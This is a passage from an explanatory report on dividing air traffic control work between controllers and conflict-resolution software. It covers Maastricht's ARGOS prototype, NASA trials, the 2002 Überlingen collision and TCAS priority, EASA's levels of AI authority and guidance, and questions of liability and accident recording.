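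Taking A back should therefore stop any message the software hasn't sent and show the controller any that the pilot hasn't answered. The controller can't delete a message that has reached the cockpit and, under the American rules described earlier, would have to replace it by voice. Neither of de Rooij's experiments tested this problem. Controllers could take flights back only in the first, where pilots obeyed instantly instead of taking ten seconds to respond as they did in the second.

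Finally, the software has to keep track of who is handling each flight. Verkade's program had a fault that affected flights a controller accepted more than a minute before they entered the sector. The program allocated these flights again at the one-minute mark, sometimes to the automation. One controller lost 15 flights this way over the two runs, some while working on a plan for them.

One of these flights came dangerously close to another. The controller had accepted the flight and cleared it to descend. The program then gave the flight to the software, which sent it directly to its exit point, towards another aircraft that the controller was climbing. Levelling off either aircraft would have solved the conflict, but neither the controller nor the software did so. The aircraft came within a mile of each other at the same level, and separation was lost for almost a minute. Verkade suggests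 that the controller may have been waiting to see whether the software would act.

### Who should resolve a mixed conflict

That encounter happened partly because responsibility was unclear. The software tried to keep its flights away from the controller's, but the controller was responsible for any mixed conflict that remained. Nothing on the screen showed when the software had run out of options.

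There are several ways to assign the responsibility. If the software has A and the controller has B, they work like this:

| Rule | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The controller resolves it | The controller turns B or takes A back | The controller first has to notice A and catch up on it |
| The controller delegates B too | The software has both aircraft and can move either | It may also change B's route or level for other reasons |
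| The software suggests a solution | The controller approves or refuses it | The controller is back to checking suggestions |
| The software moves its own flight | The software turns A | Moving B might have been better, and the two sides may react to each other |

Another possibility comes from flight-centric control, where two human controllers can face the same problem of who should act. An algorithm assigns the conflict to the controller whose flight can solve it with the smaller deviation. De Rooij and colleagues suggest also using this method between a controller and the automation. It would settle who acts, but it might often select the controller's flight when the controller is busy.

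In de Rooij's second experiment, the software left controllers to resolve mixed conflicts, those between one of its flights and one of theirs. The controllers disliked having to move their own flights when the software could simply have started a planned descent earlier, and they wanted to be able to ask it to do so. De Rooij recommends that the software resolve a mixed conflict when its own flight offers a straightforward solution, for instance when that flight has to change level anyway and the other is already at its exit level.

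Whatever the rule, the screen has to show who must act. Controllers generally appreciated that the software in that experiment flagged mixed conflicts up to eight minutes before a loss of separation. One controller suggested colouring each pair of aircraft to show who had to solve the conflict. In the crossing encounter, this would also prevent both aircraft from turning at once.

### ARGOS and the choice to start with simple traffic

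EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre wants to divide traffic in this way with ARGOS, the prototype whose separation rule grows from 5 miles now to 8 miles eight minutes ahead. ARGOS first keeps traffic free of conflicts, then tries to send each aircraft directly to its exit point, let it climb as early as possible and keep it high as long as possible. It also has to sequence aircraft at the exit and keep them inside the sector. Hendrickx lists more advanced requirements, such as solving several interactions together and deciding which flights are simple, or "basic".

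Hendrickx compares two routes to full automation, using self-driving cars as the example. The first is to automate more and more functions everywhere, which involves a long stage in which people mainly monitor machines. The second is to introduce full automation early in a restricted setting and then expand that setting. Maastricht chose the second, starting with simple traffic.

Verkade describes three stages in the plan. ARGOS would first suggest solutions, then send them by data link once the controller approves, and finally handle basic flights without supervision. Even in the last stage it could call for human help. For complex flights, Maastricht intends ARGOS to keep supporting the controller's decisions. De Rooij argues that a display of safe and unsafe options, like the one Maastricht already uses, suits those flights better than ready-made solutions, because the controller still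 makes the decision.

How much this helps depends on how much of the traffic is simple. In de Rooij's sample from the Brussels sectors, only 12 of 88 flights (14%) had no planned change of level. Adding flights that changed level by less than 5,000 feet raised the share to 36%, and adding the Amsterdam arrivals and departures raised it to 51%. The first group would be the safest to delegate but would save controllers little work. The larger groups would save more, but they include the Amsterdam arrivals that set off the conflict alerts.

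Delegated flights also need another way to check that the pilot is following a clearance, which a controller does by listening to the readback and watching for the turn. Besides comparing levels and routes with data from the aircraft, ARGOS is meant to check that the crew has set the right transponder code and radio frequency. These checks can reveal that a pilot has misunderstood a clearance, but not that the clearance itself was bad. De Rooij says the project envisages a separate system to monitor the automation for bad clearances.

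ARGOS is not yet in operation. A July 2026 contract is still for the prototype, and EUROCONTROL describes ARGOS as a future system. The experiments with Maastricht's controllers used much simpler software in a university simulator, so they provide evidence about dividing flights between controllers and automation, but not about how well ARGOS performs.

### NASA's alternative: dividing the conflicts

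NASA has tried a different division of work, in which the software handles conflicts in all the traffic instead of being assigned particular flights. In these trials, it resolved a conflict without approval if the solution stayed within set limits, and referred the rest to a controller. Mixed conflicts of the Maastricht kind don't arise, because the software can move either aircraft.

The limits prevent the software from making drastic manoeuvres, but they also mean that it hands conflicts to the controller when they have become urgent. Suppose the limit were a 30-degree turn. In the crossing encounter, the software could turn B by itself for the first 3 minutes and 17 seconds. If it found the conflict any later, perhaps because an aircraft had climbed early, it would refer the conflict to the controller with less than two minutes to go. A controller who hadn't been handling either aircraft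 would have to catch up on both.

Homola's earlier experiment gives an idea of how often this might happen. When software worked alone at triple traffic, aircraft lost separation 3.5 times per half-hour run, about once for every 20 conflicts. If the software had recognised each of these cases and referred it to a controller, the controller would have received one about every nine minutes, with the software otherwise handling some 90 aircraft.

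Controllers at Maastricht might accept part of this division. Before their simulation, de Rooij and colleagues asked the six participants questions from a NASA study about which tasks they would give to automation. As in that study, the controllers were willing to share or delegate many tasks, particularly routine work and longer-term planning, but preferred to keep short-term tactical decisions. NASA's division would leave them the most urgent of those decisions but take away the routine ones through which they normally get to know the traffic. If the flights are divided instead, controllers keep making both routine and urgent decisions, as long as they don't have to keep stepping in for the software.

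## Who has the final word in law and procedure

In most of the systems described so far, a controller can refuse the software's solution or take back control of a flight. Collision avoidance is the exception. In the last seconds before a possible collision, instructions from equipment on board the aircraft take priority over the controller's, and the controller has to stop giving instructions to the aircraft involved.

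### How a collision alert works

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), usually TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and gives pilots two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns them about an aircraft that may become a threat. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, and pilots must obey it despite the word "advisory". Researchers also use that word for suggestions to controllers.

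If both aircraft have ACAS II, their computers coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. According to EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014), the system is designed only to prevent collisions and works independently of ground equipment. It doesn't warn of a loss of separation, and it sometimes gives unnecessary alerts.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at flight level 360 near the German town of Überlingen. One was a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and the other was a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives this sequence:

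| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to flight level 350 |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew begins to descend, just as TCAS orders them to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
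| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Each aircraft descended about 1,100 feet in the last 36 seconds before the collision. If either had stayed level, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though too late to preserve the required separation, would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't intervened. The TCAS orders would also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed them, but one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

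The controller was working alone at two screens with different radio frequencies, because his colleague had gone to rest. Management had tolerated this practice for years. During maintenance that night, technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines, and the visual conflict alert was unavailable. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, but the controller didn't know it was off, and nothing on his screen showed that it was. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his own system but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone.

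The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS order. It also cited night staffing and contradictory rules on collision avoidance. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority", and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority.

### Pilots follow the alert and controllers stop instructing

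Before the accident, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, already required controllers not to change an aircraft's path once the pilot had reported a manoeuvre ordered by TCAS. It quoted this rule in a letter to governments after the accident (ICAO, 2002). The controller in Zurich never heard the pilot's report, so couldn't apply the rule.

ICAO therefore strengthened the instructions to pilots. Its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) compares Überlingen with a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, where a controller's instruction had also conflicted with an alert. It gives two reasons for following the alert. The controller may not know about the alert and may contradict it by accident. The two aircraft also receive complementary orders, so a crew that does the opposite of its order may fly towards the other aircraft.

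The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* currently requires pilots to "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew has reported an RA, the controller may not try to redirect the aircraft until the crew says it is "clear of conflict".

When an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the alert, or its pilot reports the alert, the controller stops being responsible for separating it from other aircraft directly affected. The controller becomes responsible again when they acknowledge that the aircraft is back on its clearance. If the aircraft is still returning, the controller can instead resume responsibility by issuing a new clearance, which the crew must acknowledge.

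Controllers can therefore lose responsibility for separating aircraft without knowing it. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, the Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) ordered it. Until controllers hear such a report, they can contradict the system's alert in good faith. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, recommended sending these alerts to controllers automatically.

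*TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, a legal assessment by EUROCONTROL and DFS, the German air traffic control provider, identifies another problem. If an aircraft obeys an alert and climbs towards a third aircraft that has received none, the rule could mean the controller is no longer responsible for separating those two either, although nothing else is protecting them yet. The lawyers proposed limiting the exemption to aircraft that have received alerts.

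A newer system, ACAS X, reduced the probability of a near-collision by about 20% in simulations and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. ICAO proposed introducing it without changing the procedures for pilots, so who has priority hasn't changed.

### Why suggestions don't have the same priority

The BFU argued that a pilot who gets an alert "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". That is usually true at night with seconds left, but a controller looking at a suggestion five minutes ahead often has a better basis. The controller may know that the next sector can't accept the aircraft or that the military controls the airspace beside the route, and has time to ask.

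TCAS also works because everyone involved is supposed to obey it. Suggestion software comes with no such rule for the other people who can move aircraft. In the earlier example, the software turned A right while the controller turned B left, and the two turns cancelled each other out. A duty to accept suggestions would prevent that only if the software controlled both aircraft and the controller left them alone.

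Obeying bad advice also has different consequences for pilots and controllers. Crews rarely get a TCAS order, and an unnecessary one usually leads only to a short climb or descent. A controller might see dozens of suggestions in a shift, and if controllers had to accept them all, every unsafe one would become a clearance.

The case for giving the controller priority is weaker when less time remains, though. Two minutes before the collision, software with working radar data would have had more information about the conflict than the controller in Zurich did, and could have moved one aircraft well before TCAS intervened. The software would have to stop giving instructions before the cockpit alerts began, or it could contradict them as the controller did. AWARE's tool already stops proposing small level changes in the last minute for this reason.

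### Europe's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI partly by how much authority the user keeps. In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Applied to the crossing encounter, its levels might look like this:

| Level | User's authority | What the AI might do |
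|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Full | Flag the conflict |
| 1B, assistance | Full | Suggest turning B left |
| 2A, cooperation | Full | Send the turn, while the controller can check and stop it |
| 2B, collaboration | Partial | Handle A while the controller handles B, and change this division as the traffic changes |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Limited | Handle both aircraft and alert the controller if it needs help |
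| 3B, unsupervised automation | None | Handle the sector without a controller |

EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of level 2A, but the level of a particular tool is less clear. If a controller approves a turn and the software sends it by data link, the tool could be at level 1B, because the controller made the decision. It could also be at level 2A, which includes software that carries out a user's decision. EASA tells developers to choose the higher level when in doubt.

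Control by consent and control by exception could both fall under level 2A, so a controller couldn't tell from the level alone whether it is safe to ignore a doubtful suggestion.

EASA bases a system's level on its most independent function, even when that function is off. If one system offered suggestions in busy traffic and carried out its own solutions at night, as EUROCONTROL plans for ARGOS, EASA would give it the higher level at all times. This is cautious, but the level then doesn't show whether the controller or the system is in charge at a given moment.

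The 2024 guidance covers machine-learning systems that developers train beforehand and then freeze. It leaves out software that keeps learning from its user, as some personalised tools would. It also leaves out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and rule-based programs such as Hawk.

### What EASA wants on override and explanation

European aircraft certification standards call for designs that reduce and manage human error on the flight deck. EASA found no equivalent for controllers' equipment. Air traffic control providers must assess the safety of a change, including its effect on people, but the main regulation contains "no requirements that specify the incorporation of human factors" in equipment design.

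The concept paper proposes objectives to fill this gap. At level 2A, users should get feedback in time to "double check or veto any decision/action". A veto button isn't enough if the controller learns about the turn too late to stop it. A developer could reasonably use the expiry times in the crossing encounter to test whether controllers can read, judge and stop a turn before the software sends it.

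Another EASA objective is that the system should "process and act upon a proposal rejection". AWARE's tool would probably fail this objective because it could repeat a refused suggestion 30 seconds later. EASA wrote its teaming objectives mainly for level 2B, so a simpler tool might not have to meet this one, but the controller would find repeated suggestions just as annoying.

EASA also wants collaborating systems to challenge the user by detecting poor decisions made under time pressure and proposing better ones, perhaps after recognising stress in the person's voice. The Delft experiment suggests this is difficult, because its software tried to correct decisions that participants had made deliberately.

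Explanations should help users "assess the appropriateness of the decision / action", and can come before, during or after the software acts. EASA asks developers to adjust the detail to the task, the available time and the user's expertise, and to provide more on request. This fits the trials in which controllers preferred a plain solution, particularly when they were busy.

EASA's advice on trust is less convincing. A controller who trusts the software too much may most need to see the evidence, yet EASA suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with low trust may want more.

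Two other objectives address the kind of problem that occurred in Zurich. The system should monitor whether its data are within the conditions it was designed for. It should also tell the user when operating conditions are unsafe, because controllers can compensate for a missing safeguard only if they know it is missing.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It advised regulators to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. This question is more useful than whether an override exists, and a developer could answer it with trials like those in which researchers plant rare failures.

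### The status of the European rules

The concept paper is guidance, not law. On November 10, 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and is meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that the Act identifies.

The Act affects these areas mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Lawmakers and regulators must take the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight and record-keeping, into account when they write aviation rules. A developer of a suggestion tool would then address those requirements through aviation approval.

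The 2025 proposal is a general framework. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply it to individual areas of aviation in 2026. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and controller licensing among those related to this work. The second proposal matters more to controllers because it could turn general principles into requirements for their equipment and training.

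| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Act | In force since August 1, 2024, with obligations that apply in stages |
| Concept paper, second issue | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, published in November 2025 |
| Concept paper, third issue | Draft, published on June 3, 2026, with comments due by August 12 |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026, but absent from EASA's September list of recent work |

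The draft third issue covers level 3 for the first time and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which includes rule-based programs. EASA (2026) describes level 3 operations in which the user is remote or absent. EUROCONTROL's plan to let ARGOS handle simple flights without supervision would probably fall under level 3.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the AI Act as part of a programme to "lighten the regulatory burdens" on businesses and others. EASA's September paper still describes Article 108 as the link between the Act and aviation and doesn't mention an amendment. The Act's requirements therefore still appear to reach aviation through aviation rules, but an amendment could change the requirements or their timing.

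### Britain, the United States and the controllers

Britain has kept the European collision-avoidance rule in its own law, but it left EASA after Brexit, so new EASA requirements won't automatically apply to NATS. Project Bluebird's tests could provide evidence for a British regulator, but passing a training exercise wouldn't by itself authorise software to control aircraft.

In the United States, the clearest recent statement of policy is a speech Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave on September 15, 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy* that the secretary promised "a slow roll into the airspace", in which AI would at first give controllers information instead of making decisions independently. Duffy said the tools would differ from the advanced general-purpose models that have caused wider concern.

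Duffy's main example was software that helps find routes around or through bad weather. On EASA's scale, showing the weather would be level 1A, but proposing a route would be level 1B. "Providing information" can therefore include suggestions that influence what a controller does. He was also describing the government's intentions, which a later administration could change without repealing a law.

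The American controllers' union has taken a similar position. Its president has said that humans will separate airplanes, which clearly rules out a sector without a controller. It may not rule out a controller who approves one software-generated clearance after another, since a human would still be making each decision, at least formally.

At Maastricht, management has involved controllers in ARGOS from the start. Hendrickx says they are open to discussing automation and don't see it as a threat. His slogan is that controllers should do the challenging work and leave routine work to the machine. This is a manager's account, so it can't replace a statement from the controllers' own representatives. He also leaves open who is responsible when the routine work goes wrong, which a union would presumably ask.

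### Who answers for a bad decision

Courts decide liability case by case, and the law differs between countries. EUROCONTROL and DFS argue that being "responsible" for separation has both a legal and an operational meaning, and that legal responsibility arises when others rely on a service. When pilots follow TCAS, they no longer rely on the controller, so the controller isn't liable for that part of the flight.

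The same reasoning doesn't protect a controller who accepts a bad suggestion. The pilot relies on the clearance and probably doesn't know that software proposed it. Suppose the controller accepts a right turn for B that sends it towards C. Several parties could share the blame. If C was plainly visible on the radar screen, a court might ask why the controller didn't check. If a software fault had removed C from the screen, the case against the provider or the manufacturer would be stronger.

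Refusing a good suggestion isn't harmful in itself. A controller who rejects a suggested left turn for aircraft B and safely climbs B instead has done their job. If they reject the turn and then do nothing, they have failed to separate the aircraft, which would be the same failure without the software. But the software would leave a record that a solution was on the screen, and the refusal could look worse in court than it did at the time. Even careful controllers refuse some sound suggestions, as controller S did in the earlier example.

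Controllers who expect more blame for refusing a good suggestion than for accepting a bad one have a reason to accept when in doubt. If they expect the opposite, they may ignore useful advice. An employer could reduce both pressures by judging controllers on whether their decision was reasonable given the information and time they had.

EUROCONTROL commissioned a legal study of ARGOS that used a method developed for European air traffic research. Hendrickx reports the study's forecast that liability will move from operators (the people at the controls) to organisations and producers, and that its grounds will move from negligence to defectiveness. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, whereas a product is defective if it is less safe than people were entitled to expect, even if everyone who used it was careful.

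This is plausible for flights that software handles alone. If ARGOS sent a dangerous clearance to a delegated flight, it would be hard to accuse a controller of carelessly approving it. The shift is less certain for suggestions, because the controller still makes a decision that a court can examine. Hendrickx's slides give the study's conclusion without its reasoning, and no court has tested that conclusion in a case involving ARGOS.

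A manufacturer might also try to move responsibility back to the controller by adding more confirmation buttons. That could make the legal record clearer but give the controller more to click without helping them find mistakes. EASA's list of questions for regulators to ask still includes who remains responsible under advanced automation.

### What to record

After the Überlingen collision, investigators had the radar data but no recording of the picture the controller was using, which Zurich's backup computer had generated. The BFU recommended equipment that could reproduce everything on a controller's display, including the settings, and microphones to record background sound at the workstation.

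Investigators have more to reconstruct when software makes suggestions. EASA wants developers to provide a way to record the software's inputs and outputs in order, along with its interactions with the user. For accident investigations, the recording may also need to include voice communications and images of what the user did at the workstation. Recording should start automatically, and investigators should have the tools to read the data.

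In the crossing encounter, a useful record would include when the suggestion appeared and expired, which aircraft the display showed, and any alternative the controller opened. It would also include the controller's edit or refusal, the clearance and the pilot's reply. For a delegated flight, investigators would need to know whether the controller or the software had control at each moment. In Verkade's simulation, for example, the controller may have been waiting for the software to act while two aircraft lost separation.

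Even a complete log wouldn't show whether the controller noticed C or why they refused a turn, so investigators would still have to ask. The German investigation's sole legal purpose was to prevent future accidents, and it didn't assign blame or liability. EASA's guidance on accident recordings is written for the same kind of investigation. It also covers recordings for routine safety monitoring, so a provider would need to decide who can see a controller's refusals and for what purpose.
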